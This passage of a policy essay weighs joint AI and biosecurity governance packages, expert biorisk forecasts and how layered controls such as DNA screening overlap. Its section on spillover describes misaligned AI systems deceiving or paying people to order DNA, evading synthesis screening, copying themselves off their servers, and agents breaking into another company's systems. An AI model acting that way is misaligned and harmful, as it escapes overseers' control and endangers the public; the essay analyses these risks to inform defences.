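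Universities have more administrators than start-ups, but they cannot always use them for this. A professor may run a laboratory almost independently, while the university as a whole is responsible for breaches of the federal rules on DNA purchases and dangerous research. Some support for academic laboratories is also unavailable to start-ups doing similar work. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers any researcher up to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science programme, but its special plan for laboratories is only for principal investigators or their equivalents at academic and nonprofit institutions.

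The case against exempting small organisations is strong. A pathogen made in a start-up is as dangerous as one made in a large company, and an attacker would look for whichever organisation had the lightest duties. The Belfer Center's proposed licences for sensitive laboratory equipment would require checks on buyers, approval before purchase, registration of ownership and tracking of resales. Exempting small buyers would defeat the purpose of these controls, since someone could set up a small company to avoid them.

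It is better to base duties on the work an organisation does and to help small organisations pay for them. A start-up that uses AI to analyse patient records should have almost no biosecurity duties, but one that modifies a dangerous virus should have the same duties as a large company doing the same work. Several start-ups could share a biosafety officer, or a university could provide one for a fee. Lu and Lewis want governments to run central capability tests, because leaving every developer to design its own burdens innovation. The largest AI companies could pay for the tests through a fee based on how much they spend on computing. They would probably object to subsidising competitors, but they benefit more than anyone from public confidence in biological AI.

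Large AI companies also decide who can use their models, an advantage that no subsidy removes. Anthropic used its Mythos and Opus models for protein design while it was blocking other users from doing life science research with its most capable model. It now has its own wet laboratory, wants to run drug programmes and, according to media reports, has bought a biotechnology start-up for about $400 million in stock. A spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery, and the company plans to work on diseases that others find unprofitable. It may have made every access decision for safety reasons, but a competitor that it turns away cannot verify this.

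A company in this position should apply the same checks to its own biologists as to outsiders, and keep its drug researchers away from decisions about access. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company is developing its access programme for advanced biology with the US government. Government involvement could be a partial remedy if officials can question refusals, but it could make things worse for foreign competitors if the government has commercial reasons to keep them out.

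### An order for settling conflicts

When two aims conflict, policymakers should begin with the changes that sacrifice least. They should narrow the scope, separate the users and sequence the rules, and only then decide which loss to accept. Each of the first three steps can remove part of the conflict, leaving less to settle in the hard decision at the end.

Suppose a small company in Brazil wants to develop a vaccine against a virus that is killing cattle. It wants to use an American frontier model whose developer blocks virology, and to run its experiments in a Genesis Mission robotic laboratory. The request raises all four conflicts because approval would speed up useful research, give a foreign user restricted capabilities, address a natural outbreak unrelated to AI, and impose heavy compliance costs on a company with few staff.

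Most of the project needs no special permission once the developer narrows its block. The company can use the model to read papers, plan animal trials and analyse results. The sensitive part might be a few weeks of work predicting how mutations would change which animals the virus can infect, and the developer and the laboratory need to argue only about that part.

The developer and the laboratory can then separate this company from unknown users. Brazil's agriculture ministry could confirm that the outbreak and the company are real, and a university could supervise the company's biosafety for a fee. The developer would give the company access through a logged API, for this virus and this project only, and the laboratory would run only the protocols that the university had approved. Neither would have to open its systems to every company in Brazil.

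The developer should open the access route to applicants before the block takes effect, or on the same day. Anthropic blocked biology in June 2026 and was still preparing to open its advanced biology programme to scientists in September. Governments should set up shared biosafety services before small companies have to comply, and give emergency restrictions an end date so that someone has to justify renewing them. If a danger is so serious that waiting for the access route would be reckless, the block should come first, with a public deadline for opening the route.

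Some conflict will remain after all this. The ministry could be mistaken about the company, or a company employee could misuse the results. If the developer refuses, more cattle will die and farmers will lose their income. Nobody can weigh these harms precisely, because the chance of misuse is too uncertain.

A reasonable default is to accept whichever loss people can recover from. As with pathogen data, that is usually the delay from a mistaken refusal. This means restraint for the most dangerous abilities and openness for nearly everything else. The choice is less clear during a fast-moving outbreak, when delay also causes deaths. Officials might then accept more risk of misuse for a limited time and return to the stricter rule afterwards.

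An official who answers to elected politicians should make this last decision, rather than a company alone, because a company may profit from the answer and does not bear most of the loss. The official should explain the decision publicly as far as security allows and set a date to review it. Lu and Lewis's proposal for public deliberation suits this decision better than individual cases. A citizens' panel cannot judge a request about a cattle virus within a week, but it could help decide beforehand how much delay to medicine the public would accept for a lower risk of catastrophe.

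## Judging whether a joint package improves both domains

A joint agenda is worth having only if it reduces biological risk, improves the governance of AI beyond biology, and leaves neither domain worse off. An agenda that settles every conflict fairly can still achieve little. Four published proposals are detailed enough to judge by these criteria, although none was written to meet them.

### The packages

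Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, mainly for the US federal government. The first part sets duties for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control (an AI system acting outside its developer's control), and automated research that could make the other risks worse. They would publish a report on these risks every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, question the company and publish its own review. Anthropic also describes several ways a government agency could block a dangerous model, including going to court.

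The second part covers defences that help wherever a threat comes from. For biology these include DNA screening, vetting people who handle the most dangerous pathogens, stockpiling respirators, and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. Anthropic has a similar list for cyberattacks but very little for loss of control, an agenda it calls "less mature".

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that these rules would apply directly to Anthropic's business. That makes the proposal more credible. However, the company already plans to publish regular risk reports, so a duty to publish them would burden it less than a rival that publishes none.

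The Belfer Center goes further on physical controls. Besides the licensed auditors, universal screening and equipment licences, it wants a central AI system to look for dangerous orders split between suppliers and predict how an ordered sequence might affect human cells. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security considers present risks low and would limit new rules to preventing pathogens that could cause mass casualties worldwide. Chan and colleagues offer a matrix of eight kinds of actor, from model developers to public-health agencies, showing each one's duty and how it now falls short.

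The table scores the main measures from 0 (little or no benefit) to 2 (substantial benefit). The scores are judgements and assume that a government funds and enforces each measure.

| Measure | Proposed by | Biological risk | AI beyond biology | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and public risk reports | Anthropic | 1 | 2 | One set of duties covers four risks, but most biological AI models fall outside it |
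| Independent evaluators with unredacted access | Anthropic | 1 | 2 | Outsiders can challenge the developer's conclusions on every risk |
| Licensed auditors of biosecurity safeguards | Belfer Center | 1 | 1 | They would check only biology at first, but the licensing system could expand |
| Security for model weights | Anthropic | 1 | 2 | A thief could use a stolen model for anything; no help with open-weight models |
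| Evaluation standards for AI and biology | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 1 | 1 | Results become comparable, and some methods may suit other risks |
| Cloud providers enforce access rules and monitor misuse | Chan and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Reaches some people who run open-weight models, but not those with their own hardware |
| Human approval and logs in automated laboratories | Chan and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Stops a misdirected agent before it does physical harm, but few such laboratories exist |
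| Channels for sharing intelligence about threats | Anthropic | 2 | 1 | Companies could combine clues that mean little separately |
| Synthesis screening by all suppliers | Anthropic, Belfer Center, Chan and colleagues | 2 | 0 | Works whatever tools the customer used, but does nothing about hacking or fraud |
| Licences for laboratory equipment | Belfer Center | 1 | 0 | Makes equipment harder to get, at some cost to honest laboratories |
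| Oversight of privately funded research | Anthropic, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 1 | 0 | Closes a gap in the federal research rules |
| Oversight of in silico research; managed access to sensitive data | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 1 | 0 | Acts early, but cannot withdraw data that is already public |
| Outbreak detection and response | Anthropic, Belfer Center, Chan and colleagues | 2 | 0 | Also protects against natural outbreaks and accidents |
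| Defences against cyberattacks | Anthropic | 0 | 2 | Protects hospitals, utilities and software whoever attacks them |

No measure scores 2 in both columns. Screening and outbreak defence help biology most but do almost nothing for AI governance, while the strongest AI measures help biology only somewhat. A package can therefore pass the test by including many measures of each kind, even if no single measure strongly helps both domains.

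Anthropic's framework passes as a joint package largely because it would create channels for AI companies, biotechnology companies and governments to share intelligence about threats. Congress could enact its two parts as separate laws and lose little else. The framework would make this sharing lawful but not compulsory. Its definition of a critical safety incident, like California's, covers misuse only after harm has occurred, and developers would still have no duty to warn DNA screeners about new models.

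The framework also leaves out most biological AI models. Anthropic's computing threshold is the same as the EU's, and even the 40-billion-parameter genome model falls below it. A university laboratory would not meet the financial conditions either. Anthropic suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Biological models arguably need such a threshold already.

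The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's proposal covers some of what Anthropic's omits, because it would apply to computational research and training data. On its own it would do little for AI governance beyond biology, so it would fail the test, but this is hardly a criticism of legislation that aims at one danger and would be relatively easy to pass. The Belfer Center's package would probably reduce biological risk more than any of the others. It would also impose more costs, and its central screening system would be an attractive target for spies because it would hold every customer's orders.

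Chan and colleagues don't specify laws, so their matrix is more useful for checking a package than as a package itself. Comparing it with Anthropic's framework shows, for instance, that the framework gives cloud providers no duties. The matrix also needs updating, because it lists the lack of binding verification for DNA synthesis as a gap, and the November screening policy has begun to close that gap for federally funded buyers.

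### What experts expected from combined safeguards

These scores do not measure how much safer a package would make people. The best-known attempt to estimate this is a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

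According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, think tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The table gives the experts' median forecasts.

| Scenario | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
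| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with combined safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last scenario were demanding. Developers would have to keep frontier model weights private and protect the models against attempts to get around their safeguards. Major economies would also require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

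In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the 0.4% risk with safeguards should be compared with the 1.25% figure, although the abstract gives it right after the 1.5% figure. In the 1.25% scenario, AI added 0.95 percentage points to the 0.3% baseline risk, and the safeguards removed 0.85 points, or about 89% of the increase. The 89% figure is only a rough guide, because the calculation subtracts medians that may come from different people and because screening would also reduce risks unrelated to AI.

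The result is encouraging about safeguards, but it applies to a scenario with a rule against open-weight frontier models. Anthropic's framework has no such rule, so the 0.4% is not a forecast of what that framework would achieve.

The experts also badly underestimated the pace of AI. In the survey, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025 according to Wish Pittsburgh, most respondents thought that AI would not match the best virology team until after 2030. By April 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did.

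The 1.5% forecast may be too high for the current risk, even though the condition attached to it has come true. Experts who expected the milestone after 2030, when asked to imagine it by early 2026, may have pictured AI that had advanced unexpectedly fast in every way. The forecast may have been reasonable for that scenario, but a model met the condition by doing well on one test.

Later forecasts support this reading. Parry and colleagues put a similar question to the 77 people who had predicted the results of the laboratory trial of novices, counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those with 100,000 deaths. Models had passed the virology benchmark by then, but the median was still 0.3%. Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's disappointing results for AI, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a trial in which half the participants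 completed the core tasks, the median was 1.3%. Forecasters seem to give laboratory results more weight than benchmark scores, which is sensible. Parry and colleagues did not ask about safeguards again, so their survey does not update the 0.4% figure.

A separate risk model gives numbers of a similar size. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI enables an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by one person acting alone might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper translates this increase into 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The model also relies partly on expert judgement, so its agreement with the survey is weaker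 evidence than it looks.

Forecasters disagreed enormously in all the surveys that produced these medians. The middle half of the first answers to Parry and colleagues ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Because the events are so rare, forecasters also have almost no chance to find out whether they were right. The forecasts are most useful for comparing policies, since someone who overestimates every risk may still judge correctly which safeguards would help more.

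### When two controls miss the same attempts

Much of the hope for a joint package rests on layers, with DNA screening catching what an AI developer's filter misses. How much the layers achieve together depends on whether they fail in the same cases:

share that gets through = share the first control misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people make 100 attempts at misuse and that the filter and the screening would each stop half of them. If the two controls fail independently, the filter lets 50 attempts through and screening stops half of those, leaving 25. If both controls miss the same 50 attempts, all 50 get through.

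Controls can stop many of the same attempts even when they have nothing technical in common, because some people are better at getting past all of them. Suppose half of the attempts come from novices, whom each control stops 90% of the time, and half from skilled people, whom each control stops 10% of the time. Each control then stops half of all attempts.

| Who makes the attempts | Attempts | Left after the filter | Left after screening |
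|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Skilled people | 50 | 45 | 40.5 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 41 |

The second control reduces the total by only nine, and nearly everyone who gets through is skilled. A package with this pattern would work well against beginners and poorly against trained groups and insiders.

The number of layers in a package is almost no guide to how much protection it gives, because the layers may all miss the same attempts. If each of the eight actors in the matrix from Chan and colleagues independently stopped half of the attempts, about 0.4% would get through, but half would get through if all eight missed the same ones.

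By the same arithmetic, two equally good controls that fail independently would each have to stop about two-thirds of the added risk to achieve the 89% reduction in the 2025 survey's median forecast. If they overlapped completely, each would have to stop 89%.

Real controls overlap when they share a weakness. DNA screening relies on similarity to known hazards, and Chan and colleagues trace three weaknesses to this method. It can miss redesigned sequences and split orders, and dangerous sequences become harder to pick out as reference databases fill up with relatives of pathogens. A second screener that uses the same method would not help much with any of these. Similarly, once an AI model's weights are public, all the safeguards that rely on the developer's control fail together, so they count as one layer against anyone who can download the model.

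Sharing instruments can make the two systems' failures overlap more. If an AI developer's filter and a DNA supplier's software use the same definition of a sequence of concern, a mistake in the definition affects both. The organisations can limit this risk by using different methods to detect the sequences they agree are dangerous. Customer checks complement sequence checks especially well, because a thief with a scientist's password may pass the customer check but still be stopped by the sequence check.

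NIST is well placed to measure the overlap because it tests both AI models and screeners. It could give both controls the same harmless test cases and count how many of those that pass the filter also pass screening. It cannot get this number from separate scores for each control.

### Whether biological safeguards help with other AI risks

A more ambitious claim for a joint package is that safeguards built for biological risks also protect people from cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A company that has hired outside evaluators, secured its models and set up a way to report incidents can use the same staff and systems to address several dangers.

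The claim that a joint package improves both domains is strongest for model security. Security measures that keep out thieves of every kind would also hinder an AI system that tried to copy itself to another computer. Anthropic's definition of a critical incident covers any unauthorised removal of a model's weights, whether or not a person is responsible.

Audits carry over less well. A biological evaluation measures what a model can do for someone who wants its help, whereas an evaluation for loss of control tests for things a model does without being asked. Virologists have no special skill in judging whether an AI agent is deceiving its developer. A good way to check any claimed spillover is to remove biology from the policy and see what remains. Anthropic's duties on testing, security and reporting would remain largely intact, but the Belfer Center's auditors would have little to do,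 because their job would be to enforce "AI-biosecurity safeguards".

Supporters also argue that DNA screening could limit a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend). The system would need somebody to make the DNA before it could release a pathogen. A supplier can apply the same checks whether a person or a program places the order, and an order with no verifiable customer should fail. The FAS collection proposes human approval for risky orders from AI-run laboratories, which would add another check.

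Sceptics have several good replies. An AI system that already runs a laboratory can order DNA through the laboratory's account, and one without an account might deceive or pay someone who has one. It might also be better than most people at getting past the screening software. Chan and colleagues report that every AI agent tested on one set of computer tasks beat the median expert at evading synthesis screening. Above all, a misaligned system can cause harm in many ways that don't involve biology, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

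Screening therefore blocks one route by which an out-of-control AI system might cause a catastrophe. This is a bonus, since the policy is worth having for other reasons, but it is too small to count as AI governance, so screening scores zero in that part of the table.

Automated laboratories are a better example of spillover. Chan and colleagues point out that a laboratory system told to improve some biological property could produce something dangerous because people described the goal badly. The limits, approvals and logs proposed for these laboratories would protect against this failure as well as against malicious customers. They are also among the controls developers need for AI agents in general. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet documented such a failure in a biological laboratory, so this benefit is still a prediction.

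Spillover is a reason to write general duties for AI developers and name biology among the risks they cover. It does not justify starting with a biology-only rule and assuming that protection against other dangers will follow.

### Indicators of success and signs of failure

A government could tell very little about whether a package worked from the absence of an epidemic, so it needs indicators that change sooner. If the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic were 0.3%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be about 97%. If the annual risk were 1.5%, that chance would still be about 86%.

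| Indicator | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for synthetic DNA that nobody screens | Their share falls worldwide | Approved suppliers improve while unapproved ones gain customers |
| Test cases sent through both the AI filter and DNA screening | Screening catches much of what the filter missed | Both miss the same cases |
| Warnings about new AI design tools | Screeners update their software before release | Screeners learn of the tool from the news |
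| Outside reviews of AI developers | Reviewers publish disagreements and companies respond | Companies switch to more lenient reviewers |
| Location of sensitive research | It stays where someone reviews it | It moves to private firms or countries without oversight |
| Legitimate scientists' requests for access | Providers decide quickly and explain refusals | Scientists give up or move to tools without safeguards |
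| AI risks other than biology | Reviews find and fix cyber and control problems | Biological tests improve while other tests lapse |

Activity moving to unregulated suppliers is the most important sign of failure, because every other domestic figure could look good while it happened. In 2018, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* estimated that about 20% of the synthesis market was unscreened, which gives a rough baseline. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes adoption as still limited, with cost a major barrier, and cites £0.95 per gene-length order for checking a customer's legitimacy. Governments should track the number of suppliers that don't screen as well as their market share, since someone planning harm needs only one such supplier.

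Research can move to other countries too. According to *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026), fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of dual-use research. If a country tightened its rules and its scientists sent their riskiest experiments to partners abroad, the country would host fewer dangerous projects, but no one would be safer. Funders could check for this by comparing where their grantees ran experiments before and after the change.

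Some figures that officials can easily collect are misleading. A fall in flagged DNA orders might mean that screening has deterred people, or that they are buying from someone else. Test purchases from unapproved suppliers would help distinguish the two. A high refusal rate is also poor evidence that a model is safe. Chan and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models' refusals poorly predicted the risk of the protein sequences the models produced.

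Before a package takes effect, governments should decide which results would make them change it. For example, a law could require the Department of Commerce to propose wider coverage if unapproved suppliers gained market share for two years in a row. It could also end a restriction on data automatically if experiments showed that models trained without that data were no less dangerous. Without such commitments, officials can present almost any result as progress, including either a rise or a fall in the number of suspicious orders.
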